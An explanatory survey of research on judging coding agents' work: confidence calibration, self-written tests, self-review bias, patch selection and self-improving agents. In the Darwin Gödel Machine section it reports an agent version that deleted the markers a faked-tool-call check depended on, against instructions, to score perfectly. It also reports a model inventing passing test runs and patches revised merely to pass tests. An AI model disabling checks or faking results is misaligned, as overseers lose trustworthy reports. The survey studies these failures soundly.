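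King and colleagues' own method breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, for example that the reported bug is gone and that nothing else broke. A model rates each claim separately, and the method multiplies the ratings together. This lowers high ratings sharply, so five claims at 90% each give 59% overall. With Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge, the method reduced the ECE on the coding tasks from 0.18 to 0.09, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.57. The method seems mainly to correct overconfidence. It would help a team decide how much review the agent's work needs as a whole, but would be less useful for choosing which patches to review.

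Agents also still overestimate their chances of success when they make forecasts before starting a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that every model it tested on command-line tasks was overconfident. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder of two benchmarks, but by less than their success rates fell.

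### Two attempts at the same task

A high AUROC can come entirely from recognising which tasks are easy. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task, of which nine succeed, and ten at a hard task, of which one succeeds. If it rates every attempt at the easy task at 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one at 0.1, the AUROC across all 20 attempts is 0.90. These ratings wouldn't help maintainers choose between five patches for the same task, because all five would get the same rating.

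Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, used 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents to separate the ability to rank runs across tasks from the ability to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task. They trained several outside monitors to predict success from the early part of a run. Seeing the agent's first steps made the monitors somewhat better at ranking runs across tasks, but they did no better than chance at distinguishing attempts at the same task. On that comparison, the most sophisticated monitor, a small language model that read the first 20,000 tokens of each run, had an AUROC of 0.50 (interval 0.48 to 0.51). In almost 88% of the runs in the main collection, the agent had already run a test by that point.

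In replays of the recorded runs, letting every run finish did better and used fewer tokens than stopping some runs early and restarting them in 216 of 224 combinations of settings, whether the runs to restart were chosen at random or using the monitor's predictions. Using the predictions solved up to 2 percentage points more tasks than choosing at random, but nearly all of that gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks.

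These monitors were separate from the agent and were given only the beginning of each run, so the agent might still be able to recognise its best attempt at a task after finishing. But the AUROCs reported by Kaddour, Barkan and their colleagues are calculated across attempts at different tasks, so they aren't evidence of this ability.

### Training an agent to forecast

Developers train most agents by rewarding success, but they can also reward honest forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state its confidence *c* at every step and gave it an extra reward of 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns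 0.43.

The agent, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, played a text game about household chores. Training reduced its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at the game. From its first step, it could recognise many of the tasks it was going to fail. Like the monitors of coding agents, it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara's experiments did not include programming, and a large coding agent might respond differently to this training.

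A model's internal activity may contain information about whether its work is correct. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes predictors that use the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter coding model. On Bash, SQL and Python tasks, the best predictor had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.84, compared with 0.56 to 0.63 for a method based on the model's output probabilities. The best predictor also did far better than agents' self-reports in the studies above, though the tasks were different. This approach needs access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest commercial agents don't give their customers.

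Prompts can somewhat improve a model's confidence estimates. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had Gemini models list the main claims a draft depended on, rate each one, and recheck the weakest before submitting. Accuracy and confidence estimates improved in all five models. Unlike a change of tone in the prompt, the recheck gives the model new evidence.

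### Predicting success from the outside

A forecast doesn't have to come from the agent. If many agents have already tried similar tasks, their results show what makes a task hard. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrowed a method that examiners use for school tests. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and estimates the probability of success as

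P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Ge and colleagues estimated abilities and difficulties from public benchmark results, then trained a model to predict the difficulty of new tasks from their descriptions, code, tests and reference patches.

Ge and colleagues' best version had an AUROC of 0.76 on SWE-Bench Pro tasks left out of the training. This isn't comparable with the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for agents' own forecasts before the work, because Ge and colleagues pooled the results of many agents. Ranking strong agents above weak ones is enough to raise the score on pooled results. Predicting each agent's average success rate for every task scored 0.66 on the same data. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski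 and Meyer (2026) assumed that every task was equally difficult and still got an AUROC of 0.72 on results from 17 benchmarks. An agent that forecasts its own success can't raise its score this way, because its ability is the same on every task.

Ranking tasks by difficulty is a fairer test of the predictor. Krsteski and Meyer measured this with a rank correlation, which is 0 for an unrelated order and 1 for a perfect one. Their best predictor reached 0.40 when it had trained on tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.23 on a benchmark it had never seen. If predicted and actual difficulty are roughly normally distributed, it ordered about 64% and 58% of task pairs correctly. In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) got higher correlations on software repairs alone, from 0.48 to 0.62, or about 66% to 72% of pairs. They also found that largely the same tasks are hard for different groups of agents,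 so results from last year's agents are still useful for ranking tasks even after success rates have risen.

Some of this accuracy depends on information that nobody has when a bug is new. Many of DARE's 151 features describe the reference patch or its tests, such as how many functions the fix changed. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also predicts success partly from features of the reference patch. These features are fine for studying a benchmark, but the calendar library's maintainers have no reference patch for a new bug. When Ge and colleagues used only the problem statement, their AUROC on SWE-Bench Pro was about 0.72, which kept more than half of the gain over the simple average.

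Outside predictors probably rank tasks at least as well as agents do if they have results from similar work. But their predictions are easier to make, because a task's average difficulty across many agents is more stable than the outcome of one run. They also make the same prediction for every attempt an agent makes at a task, so they cannot help choose between its patches.

The simplest predictor of whether a patch is correct, apart from the agent's own forecast, is the agent's past success rate. If a team has the agent redo 50 old pull requests and 30 pass, the team can start from a 60% estimate for similar new work. The team can also record the agent's forecast for each of the 50 tasks and check whether the agent succeeded more often when its forecast was higher. The forecasts don't improve on the 60% estimate if it didn't.

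## Agent-written tests and self-review as evidence

If an agent has succeeded on 60% of past tasks, that rate is the same for every new patch, so a team has to check a patch to learn more about it. Most agents test or reread their code before submitting it. But a check designed by the agent that wrote the patch can repeat that agent's mistakes.

Suppose an agent reads a report that a 9 a.m. meeting in Helsinki shows up two hours late in London. It treats the problem as specific to London, so it makes `parse_date` convert every time to London time and drop the zone. Then it writes a test in which `09:00+02:00` must become `07:00`. The test passes and the London user sees the right time, but in Helsinki the meeting now appears at 7 a.m., two hours early. The test correctly shows that the code does what the agent intended, even though that intention was wrong.

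### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 35% of an agent's patches are correct and a check passes 95% of the correct ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a patch is correct once it has passed:

P(correct, given a pass) = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

As in the Rogan–Gladen formula, *p* is the share of patches that are correct, *s* the chance that a correct patch passes, and *f* the chance that a wrong one does. The share of passing patches that are correct is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *p* is 0.35 and *s* is 0.95, a check that passes 70% of wrong patches gives 0.3325 / (0.3325 + 0.455), or 42%. A check that passes only 20% of them gives 0.3325 / (0.3325 + 0.13), or 72%. The difference comes entirely from *f*, because *p* and *s* are the same in both cases.

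A failure can be more informative than a pass. With the weaker check, a patch that fails has only an 8% chance of being correct, so an agent's own tests may be useful for discarding patches even if passing them is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

Adding a check helps only if its errors differ from those of the existing checks. A second check with the same error rates as the weaker one but independent errors would raise confidence from 42% to 50%. If it passed exactly the same wrong patches, confidence would stay at 42%.

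### Tests the agent writes for itself

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's own code distorts its tests. Five models wrote solutions to short Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, excluding any that failed more than half of the reference tests. The models then wrote tests either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new session with only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution. Tests from the continued conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests from the new session detected about 25%.

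Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the other tests did, but detected it more. The other tests must often have used a suitable input but expected the wrong result. Writing more tests did not solve this. One prompting technique led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but they caught fewer faults. Similarly, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models were shown buggy code, 3.84% of their tests passed on the buggy code and failed on the fixed code, while 2.98% failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code.

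Tests that detect 14% of faults pass 86% of wrong patches. Assuming they still pass 95% of correct ones, a pass would raise the probability that a patch is correct from 35% to 37%, or to 41% with tests written in a new session. These figures won't apply to whole repositories, because the problems were short and the researchers had removed the most obvious faults. But they show that a new session is only a partial remedy, since the same model can misread the same description twice.

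Asking agents to write tests seems to make little difference to whether they resolve tasks in real repositories. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. When a revised prompt told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it resolved 359 tasks, the same number as before. When Kimi K2 Thinking was told not to write tests, it resolved 13 fewer tasks and used about half as many input tokens. The drop in resolved tasks was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a drop of up to 6 percentage points.

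The study doesn't show that running code is useless, because the agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out code on the command line. It also suggests that agents use test files largely to observe what the code does. For all five models that wrote enough tests to compare, the files contained more statements that printed a value than assertions that checked one. The agent has to judge a printed value itself, so if it wrongly expects `07:00`, it won't notice the error.

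#### What running the code adds

An agent can correct its mistakes about what code does by running the code. If the agent wrongly assumes that a library function keeps the time zone, the printed result will show the error, whereas an agent that only rereads the patch may repeat the assumption. Running the code can't correct a mistake about what the user wanted, because someone still has to supply the expected result. A project's existing tests are useful here because other people chose their expected results, although those tests didn't catch the original bug.

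A team can check how sensitive an agent's tests are by deliberately breaking the code and seeing whether the tests fail. *SWE Atlas* grades test-writing partly this way, and found that stronger models wrote fewer but more precise tests. This method exposes weak tests, but not tests based on a misunderstanding of the task. The London test, for example, would fail after almost any deliberate damage to the London conversion, but would still pass with the wrong feature.

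#### Editing a patch until it passes

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used a more independent arrangement, in which one system wrote a patch and another, running the same model, wrote a test from the issue and the old code without using that patch. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of 449 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests or broke existing ones. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the patches that passed the generated test failed in this way. Some of the failing patches may have been correct, since SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests are sometimes too strict.

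The researchers then let the model revise the patch or the test when a patch failed. With Claude, this produced 22 more passing patches, of which 14 were wrong. In one Django task, the problem was that the admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation. The generated test covered only the example from the issue, and the model revised its patch until it passed. But the new version displayed a placeholder for data that cannot be written as JSON, while the hidden test requires Django to keep showing such data in Python's notation.

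Of the patches that passed on the first attempt, 22% were wrong, compared with 64% of those that passed only after revision. The revised patches came from tasks that were already difficult for the model, which probably explains part of the difference. But the model also revised them to pass the test, and a change can pass a test without solving the problem. Teams should therefore record whether an agent's patch passed on the first attempt or only after revision.

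### When a model rates its own patch

Agents also review their patches by reading them, and the ratings they give depend partly on where the patch appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in several settings. In one, a model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench issue and rated its correctness out of 10, and the researchers compared the ratings with the test results.

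The models rated patches under three conditions. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the fresh-context condition, the user presented the patch in a new conversation as a proposal from an unnamed source. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same turn. It fell mainly because presenting patches as the model's own work raised the ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones.

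Khullar and colleagues call this effect *self-attribution bias*. It was strongest when the model had written the patch and the conversation presented it that way. Neither a claim of authorship nor the conversation format is enough to produce the bias alone. In a fresh conversation, changing the stated author of an insecure patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when another model's patch appeared as the judge's own earlier reply. A developer who tests a reviewing model only on other people's code could therefore miss the bias.

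The effect can matter for security. In another setting, the researchers planted code comments that led models to write vulnerable patches. In one comparison, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

Self-attribution bias differs from *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over others, such as when an agent chooses its own date fix over a colleague's better one. An agent shows self-attribution bias when it rates its fix 8 out of 10 just after writing it but 4 out of 10 in a new conversation. Choosing one's own work can be reasonable, since a strong model's patch may be the better one, but that can't justify two ratings for the same patch. A new conversation avoids most self-attribution bias, but it may leave self-preference in place. Earlier research that Khullar and colleagues cite attributes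 self-preference to familiarity, and a model's own style is familiar in any conversation.

#### Why the ratings were so accurate

An AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches, also in separate sessions. The way the two groups generated patches probably explains much of this difference. In Khullar and colleagues' test, each model received the code and wrote its patch in one pass, without running anything. Some of these patches may have contained plain mistakes, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. An agent in a full run would have seen the error message and fixed the mistake. The faults left after a full run are mostly ones the agent didn't notice, so they are harder to find by reading.

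The choice of tasks may also have raised the AUROC. Khullar and colleagues used issues that an older model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, had failed to solve, in order to get more wrong patches. Having more wrong patches shouldn't by itself make them easier to recognise. But the remaining issues may have included some that newer models could solve cleanly and others that were far too hard to solve in a single pass. A judge can get a high AUROC on such a mixture by recognising which issues are too hard.

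Even so, 0.99 is surprisingly high given the known faults in SWE-bench's tests. If a perfect judge rated every correct patch equally highly, its AUROC would fall below 0.99 once more than 2% of the patches that failed the tests were in fact correct. Either the tests were unusually reliable on these tasks, or the models had other information about the result, such as a memory of the reference patch. The difference between the conditions is better evidence than the 0.99, because the models rated the same kind of patches in each condition. The study did not include long agent sessions, so the size of the difference in those is unknown.

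#### Reviewing work from full agent runs

Results from full runs are much worse. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had agents carry out sequences of requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten models then reviewed the finished work without knowing which agent had written it. The researchers paired each wrong implementation with a correct one that the same agent had written for the same request in another attempt. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

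Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model's acceptance rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for correct implementations than for wrong ones. If 35% of patches are correct, a lenient model's approval could therefore raise the probability that a patch is correct to at most 39%, and a strict model's approval could raise it to at most 46%.

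This test was hard because every wrong implementation had already passed its author's own checks, and the pairing removed differences in task difficulty that could have served as a clue. But a team that reviews its agent's submissions faces the same selection, because it sees only work the agent considered finished. Instructions to review more carefully don't reliably help, as the mixed results in Foresight-SWE showed.

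### Choosing among several attempts

An agent gains little from writing several patches if it can't recognise a correct one. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a good selection method can improve results. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt. For 64.4% of the tasks, at least one of its 26 attempts was correct.

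One trained model wrote tests for the attempts, and another read each attempt and predicted whether it had succeeded. Choosing a patch by its test results, including results from the project's existing tests, solved 43.7% of the tasks, and choosing by the second model's predictions solved 42.8%. A combined method solved 51%. It shortlisted patches by the second model's scores, chose the one that passed the most tests, and used the scores again to break ties.

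The two methods work well together because they fail for different reasons. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the leading correct and wrong patches, so many patches tied. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The reader could separate tied patches, but it relied heavily on the agent's account of its own work. In one failed run, it gave most weight to passages where the agent said its fix worked. These accounts still contained useful information, since the reader's result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it saw only the patches.

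The same experiment roughly measures how much running code adds to reading it. The reader alone reached 42.9%. Adding the project's existing tests, whose expectations came from other people, raised the result to 47.4%, and adding the model-generated tests raised it to 51%.

Srinivasan and colleagues' monitors, which saw only the beginning of a run, could not tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Jain and colleagues' trained judges could do so to some extent once the attempts were finished. But even the combined method recovered only 55% of the possible gain over a single attempt, and on about 13% of the tasks it chose a wrong patch when a correct one was available. Their agent was weak by current standards, so the proportions may differ for newer agents.

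### A new session, another model or a person

A new session removes the conversation that shaped the patch. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, this nearly doubled the share of faults that tests detected, and in Khullar and colleagues' it restored the accuracy of the ratings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 planted errors in 30 documents and pieces of code, either in the session that had produced the work or in a new one. Its score, which combined the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 27.1% in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, and the difference was not significant.

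Song also had other models review the same material. GPT-5.4 did about as well as Claude in a new session, but the two found partly different errors. With one review each, they found a combined 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from using a different model. A small Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

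Planted errors are not a good test of shared misunderstandings, though, because Claude had not made these mistakes itself and had no particular reason to overlook them. A different model might help more with errors that come from the author's beliefs. Song's study is also small, and none of the records of Claude's reviews include the model's original output.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied code review using models' real mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned either the original or a corrected version.

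| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5's review of its own work is the best evidence here that rereading can help, since it fixed 21 solutions and broke only 6. The results don't show that a different model is generally a better reviewer, because GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it may have been solving the problems again rather than reviewing them, since Claude working alone solved 106 problems at about half the cost of the pair, which solved 104. Solving a problem again is less useful when both models find it difficult.

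Different models can also share mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more alike.

People can know things about a project that aren't in the code or the request. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of the files that instruct coding agents. Three AI reviewers each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised, and together they raised 6.9%. The AI reviewers focused more on formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed that something was missing or untrue. These files are mostly prose about how a team wants to work, so agents may do better on ordinary code. The comparison also measures only what the AI reviewers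 missed, though people will have missed things too.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations about ordinary code from 300 projects. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions made by people and 16.6% of those made by agents. Adoption doesn't measure correctness, because a programmer may ignore a sound suggestion from an agent or accept a poor one from a senior colleague. Agents also rarely got an independent check from one another. In 94% of the conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, the same agent had written the code.

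### The case for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace people as the standard reviewers of routine changes because they can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team more cheaply. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and agents produce code faster than anyone can read it. If people must approve all of it, they will either hold up the work or approve it without real scrutiny. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change, and keep people for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

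Good evidence supports the criticism of human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub collection received no review, and that agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. Human approval also doesn't guarantee that code works, since maintainers had merged every defect in Foresight-SWE. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes 30 merged changes in which agents tried to make programs faster. When the researchers reran them, 9 showed no significant gain or made performance worse, and the tests included with the changes could not have revealed this.

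The claim that agents are ready to take over is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on the rise in SWE-bench scores, which measure how well agents write patches, a different skill from judging them. The ten models in Cuadron and Gupta's study completed 66% to 84% of the requests they received but were barely better than chance at reviewing the results.

Monperrus recognises that a model may overlook the same faults it tends to produce, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. This helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and it also rejects more correct patches. If three strict reviewers each independently accept half of the correct patches, all three will approve only one correct patch in eight. Another suggestion is that reviewing agents should say when they are unsure, but agents' confidence is still a poor guide to which patches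 are wrong.

None of these studies had people and agents review the same ordinary patches and then compared both sets of reviews with what happened later. Pull requests with known later defects, such as those in Foresight-SWE, would suit this comparison if the set also included changes that caused no trouble. Until someone makes this comparison, the evidence better supports using agents as additional reviewers than as the only ones.

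A person can also provide an independent check without reading the patch. In part of their study, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the work. Agents fixed 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, compared with 8% to 30% without the message. Starting again without the message did not help. False alarms did little harm on their own, as about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left correct work passing. Hidden tests triggered the message, and someone trying out a feature would miss some of the faults those tests caught, but even a user who can't read code can notice that a meeting is at the wrong time.

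Stating the expected result in advance takes even less effort. Before the agent starts on the date bug, a maintainer could write down that `09:00+02:00` must keep its time zone. This takes a minute and rules out the London misreading, which an agent reviewing the patch might well repeat. Monperrus would keep people involved when correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. That applies even to a small, routine repair like the date bug if only the maintainers know which hour the calendar should show.

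## Using repository scores to choose and improve agents

Suppose the calendar library's team turns 60 old pull requests into replay tasks, and its agent resolves 30 of them. The agent studies its failures, rewrites its own search tool and tries the 60 tasks again. If the new version resolves 33, the team keeps it, and that version makes the next change. The team could also change the agent's prompts or retrain its model, and use the score to decide which changes to keep.

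The three extra passes might mean that the new tool works, but they might also be luck, or the agent might have found a way to pass the tests without solving the tasks. The more versions the team tries, the more it needs to know which of these happened.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a real coding agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark score. The search starts from one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, but only by overwriting the whole file. It changes the agent's scaffold but not its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

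The program keeps an *archive* of every version that can still edit code. To make a new version, it first draws a parent from the archive at random, giving each candidate the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks the candidate solved and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. A candidate that solved 50% and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless candidate that solved 20%. After four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. Weak versions keep a small chance because they may contain an idea that pays off later. In the line of versions that led to the final agent, the score fell below the parent's twice.

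Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed, along with the parent's patch, the hidden tests and their results. It then writes an issue proposing one general improvement. The parent creates the new version by editing its own code to resolve the issue.

Testing then happens in stages to save money. The new version first tries 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, to check whether it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it tries another 140. Even so, a search that made 80 versions took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

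The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its ancestors had gained the ability to view selected lines of a file, replace exact pieces of text, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. When the original agent made all the changes, so improved versions never modified themselves, the best score was only 39.0%. Without the archive, it was 23.0%. But each of these reduced searches cost about $10,000, less than half the cost of the full search, so some of the difference may come from the extra spending.

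#### Results on other tasks and models

The 50% score is not a held-out result, because the same tasks helped choose the agent and o1 had read some of their hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues checked the changes and found no memorised answers. The best evidence that the search found something generally useful comes from their test on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages that played no part in the search. The agent scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

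The other transfer tests are less convincing. A second search, run on Polyglot, produced an agent that scored 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On 200 tasks, a gap that small could be chance. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the first search scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%, a large gain, but this test used SWE-bench tasks again. The Polyglot agent's new scaffold helped little with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent, a difference of about three exercises.

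#### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the search to fix a fault in the agent itself. In long sessions, Claude sometimes made up a test run with passing results. The scaffold put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the check counted this as a faked tool call. Versions of the agent could score up to 2.0.

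One version got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could still invent test runs without the check detecting them. Another version made some real progress on the fault and scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored the version that disabled the check.

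Zhang and colleagues found that such cases were more common when agents could see the checking code. These agents could not see it, but hiding it was not enough because the check relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. A team should keep everything the verdict depends on where the agent cannot change it.

### Three other self-improving agents

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe SICA, which also edits its own code. They report that much of its early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. SICA builds on its best version so far, and its results can depend heavily on the quality of the first few ideas. When Zhang and colleagues imitated this rule in their own system, the system reached 39.7% instead of 50.0%.

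In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each change starts from one failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent compare attempts. If an agent fails two tasks in the same way, the cause is more likely a general weakness than an accident. If one agent solves a task and another fails it, the failing agent can look for what the successful one did differently and adapt it.

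Weco AI's AIDE² improves an agent that does machine-learning research, using tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored each version of the agent on private data that it never saw while working. AIDE² kept a rewritten version only if its average private score beat the best so far. It kept 7 of 99 proposed versions in eight days.

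| System | Version it changes next | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Any in the archive, favouring high scores and few offspring | 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of Verified |
| SICA | The best so far | 17% to 53% on a random subset of Verified |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | One from a promising line | 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 Verified tasks |
| AIDE² | The best so far | 0.703 to 0.778 in average private score |

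We can't rank the four methods by their rises, because the systems began with different models and had different amounts left to gain. The Mendel Gödel Machine's ten-point rise also represents only six of 60 tasks. On the same tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well, scored 73.3%, three tasks fewer than the Mendel Gödel Machine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repeated searches, and another pair of searches might reverse the order of the two systems.

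Their transfer results are more informative. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent's score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%. Liu and colleagues then ran both finished agents on part of SWE-Bench Pro. The starting agent scored 16.7% there, the Huxley agent 13.3%, and the Mendel agent 26.7%. The Huxley agent's 27-point gain on the tasks used for the search therefore brought no visible improvement on harder repository work.

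#### What AIDE²'s hidden evaluation protects

The version being tested can't see AIDE²'s private scores, so it can't tune its answers to them. But those scores still determine which versions are kept, and the agent that proposes rewrites can read the scores of all earlier versions. The private data is therefore a selection set for choosing agents. Srikanth and colleagues make the same point, and they tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the search.

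The final agent, from step 85, did better than the starting agent on all four benchmarks. It also matched or beat a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the benchmarks, even though AIDE² accepted two more changes as improvements after that step. One of the changes in the final agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was sensible, but some of the rise in the private score may have come from this change to the grading.

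Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an agent that is better at research is better at improving agents, which must be true for self-improvement to speed up. They had the version from step 47 and the human-built agent each run the search three times. The final scores averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Three trials each are too few to rule out a difference, but there is no sign yet that the improvement speeds up.

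### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the calendar team's agent writes 20 new versions of itself, each of which would resolve half of all such tasks in the long run. If each version gets its own random sample of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or 6.5 percentage points. Any one version has about an 8% chance of scoring 60% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 80%.

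For a true rate *p* and *n* tasks, the expected score of the best version is approximately

*p* + *κ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *κ* is the average value of the largest of *K* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 versions, the expected best score is 50 + 1.87 × 6.5, or about 62%. The team would see a gain of 12 points although nothing had improved. With 600 tasks for each version, the false gain would shrink to about 4 points.

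Luck of this kind cannot explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise. If all 80 versions had stayed at a true rate of 20%, we would expect the best to score about 33% on 60 tasks, well short of the observed 50%. On Polyglot, however, the winning agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used to choose it and 30.7% on the full set. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 exercises were not easier for it. The measured gain fell from 24 points to 16.5 on the full set, which included those 50 exercises, so the gain on the remaining exercises was smaller still.

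#### When all versions try the same tasks

Teams usually give every version the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every score goes up together, which doesn't help any version beat the others. Only the part of the error that differs between versions can produce a false winner. If the scores of two equally good versions have a correlation of *r* across possible samples of tasks, the formula becomes

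*p* + *κ* × √(1 − *r*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *r* = 0.5, the expected best of the 20 scores falls from 62% to about 58.5%. The shared error can still make the winner look better than it is, as it would if the set of tasks were easy. But this error averages out over many possible sets, and it mostly cancels when the team compares the winner with the starting agent on the same tasks.

Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate that part as

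*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the versions' true rates and *e* is that of the errors they don't share. If the true rates vary by 3 points and the separate errors by 4.6, the genuine share is 30%. The best of 20 versions would then lead the average by about 10 points, and about 3 of those would be real.

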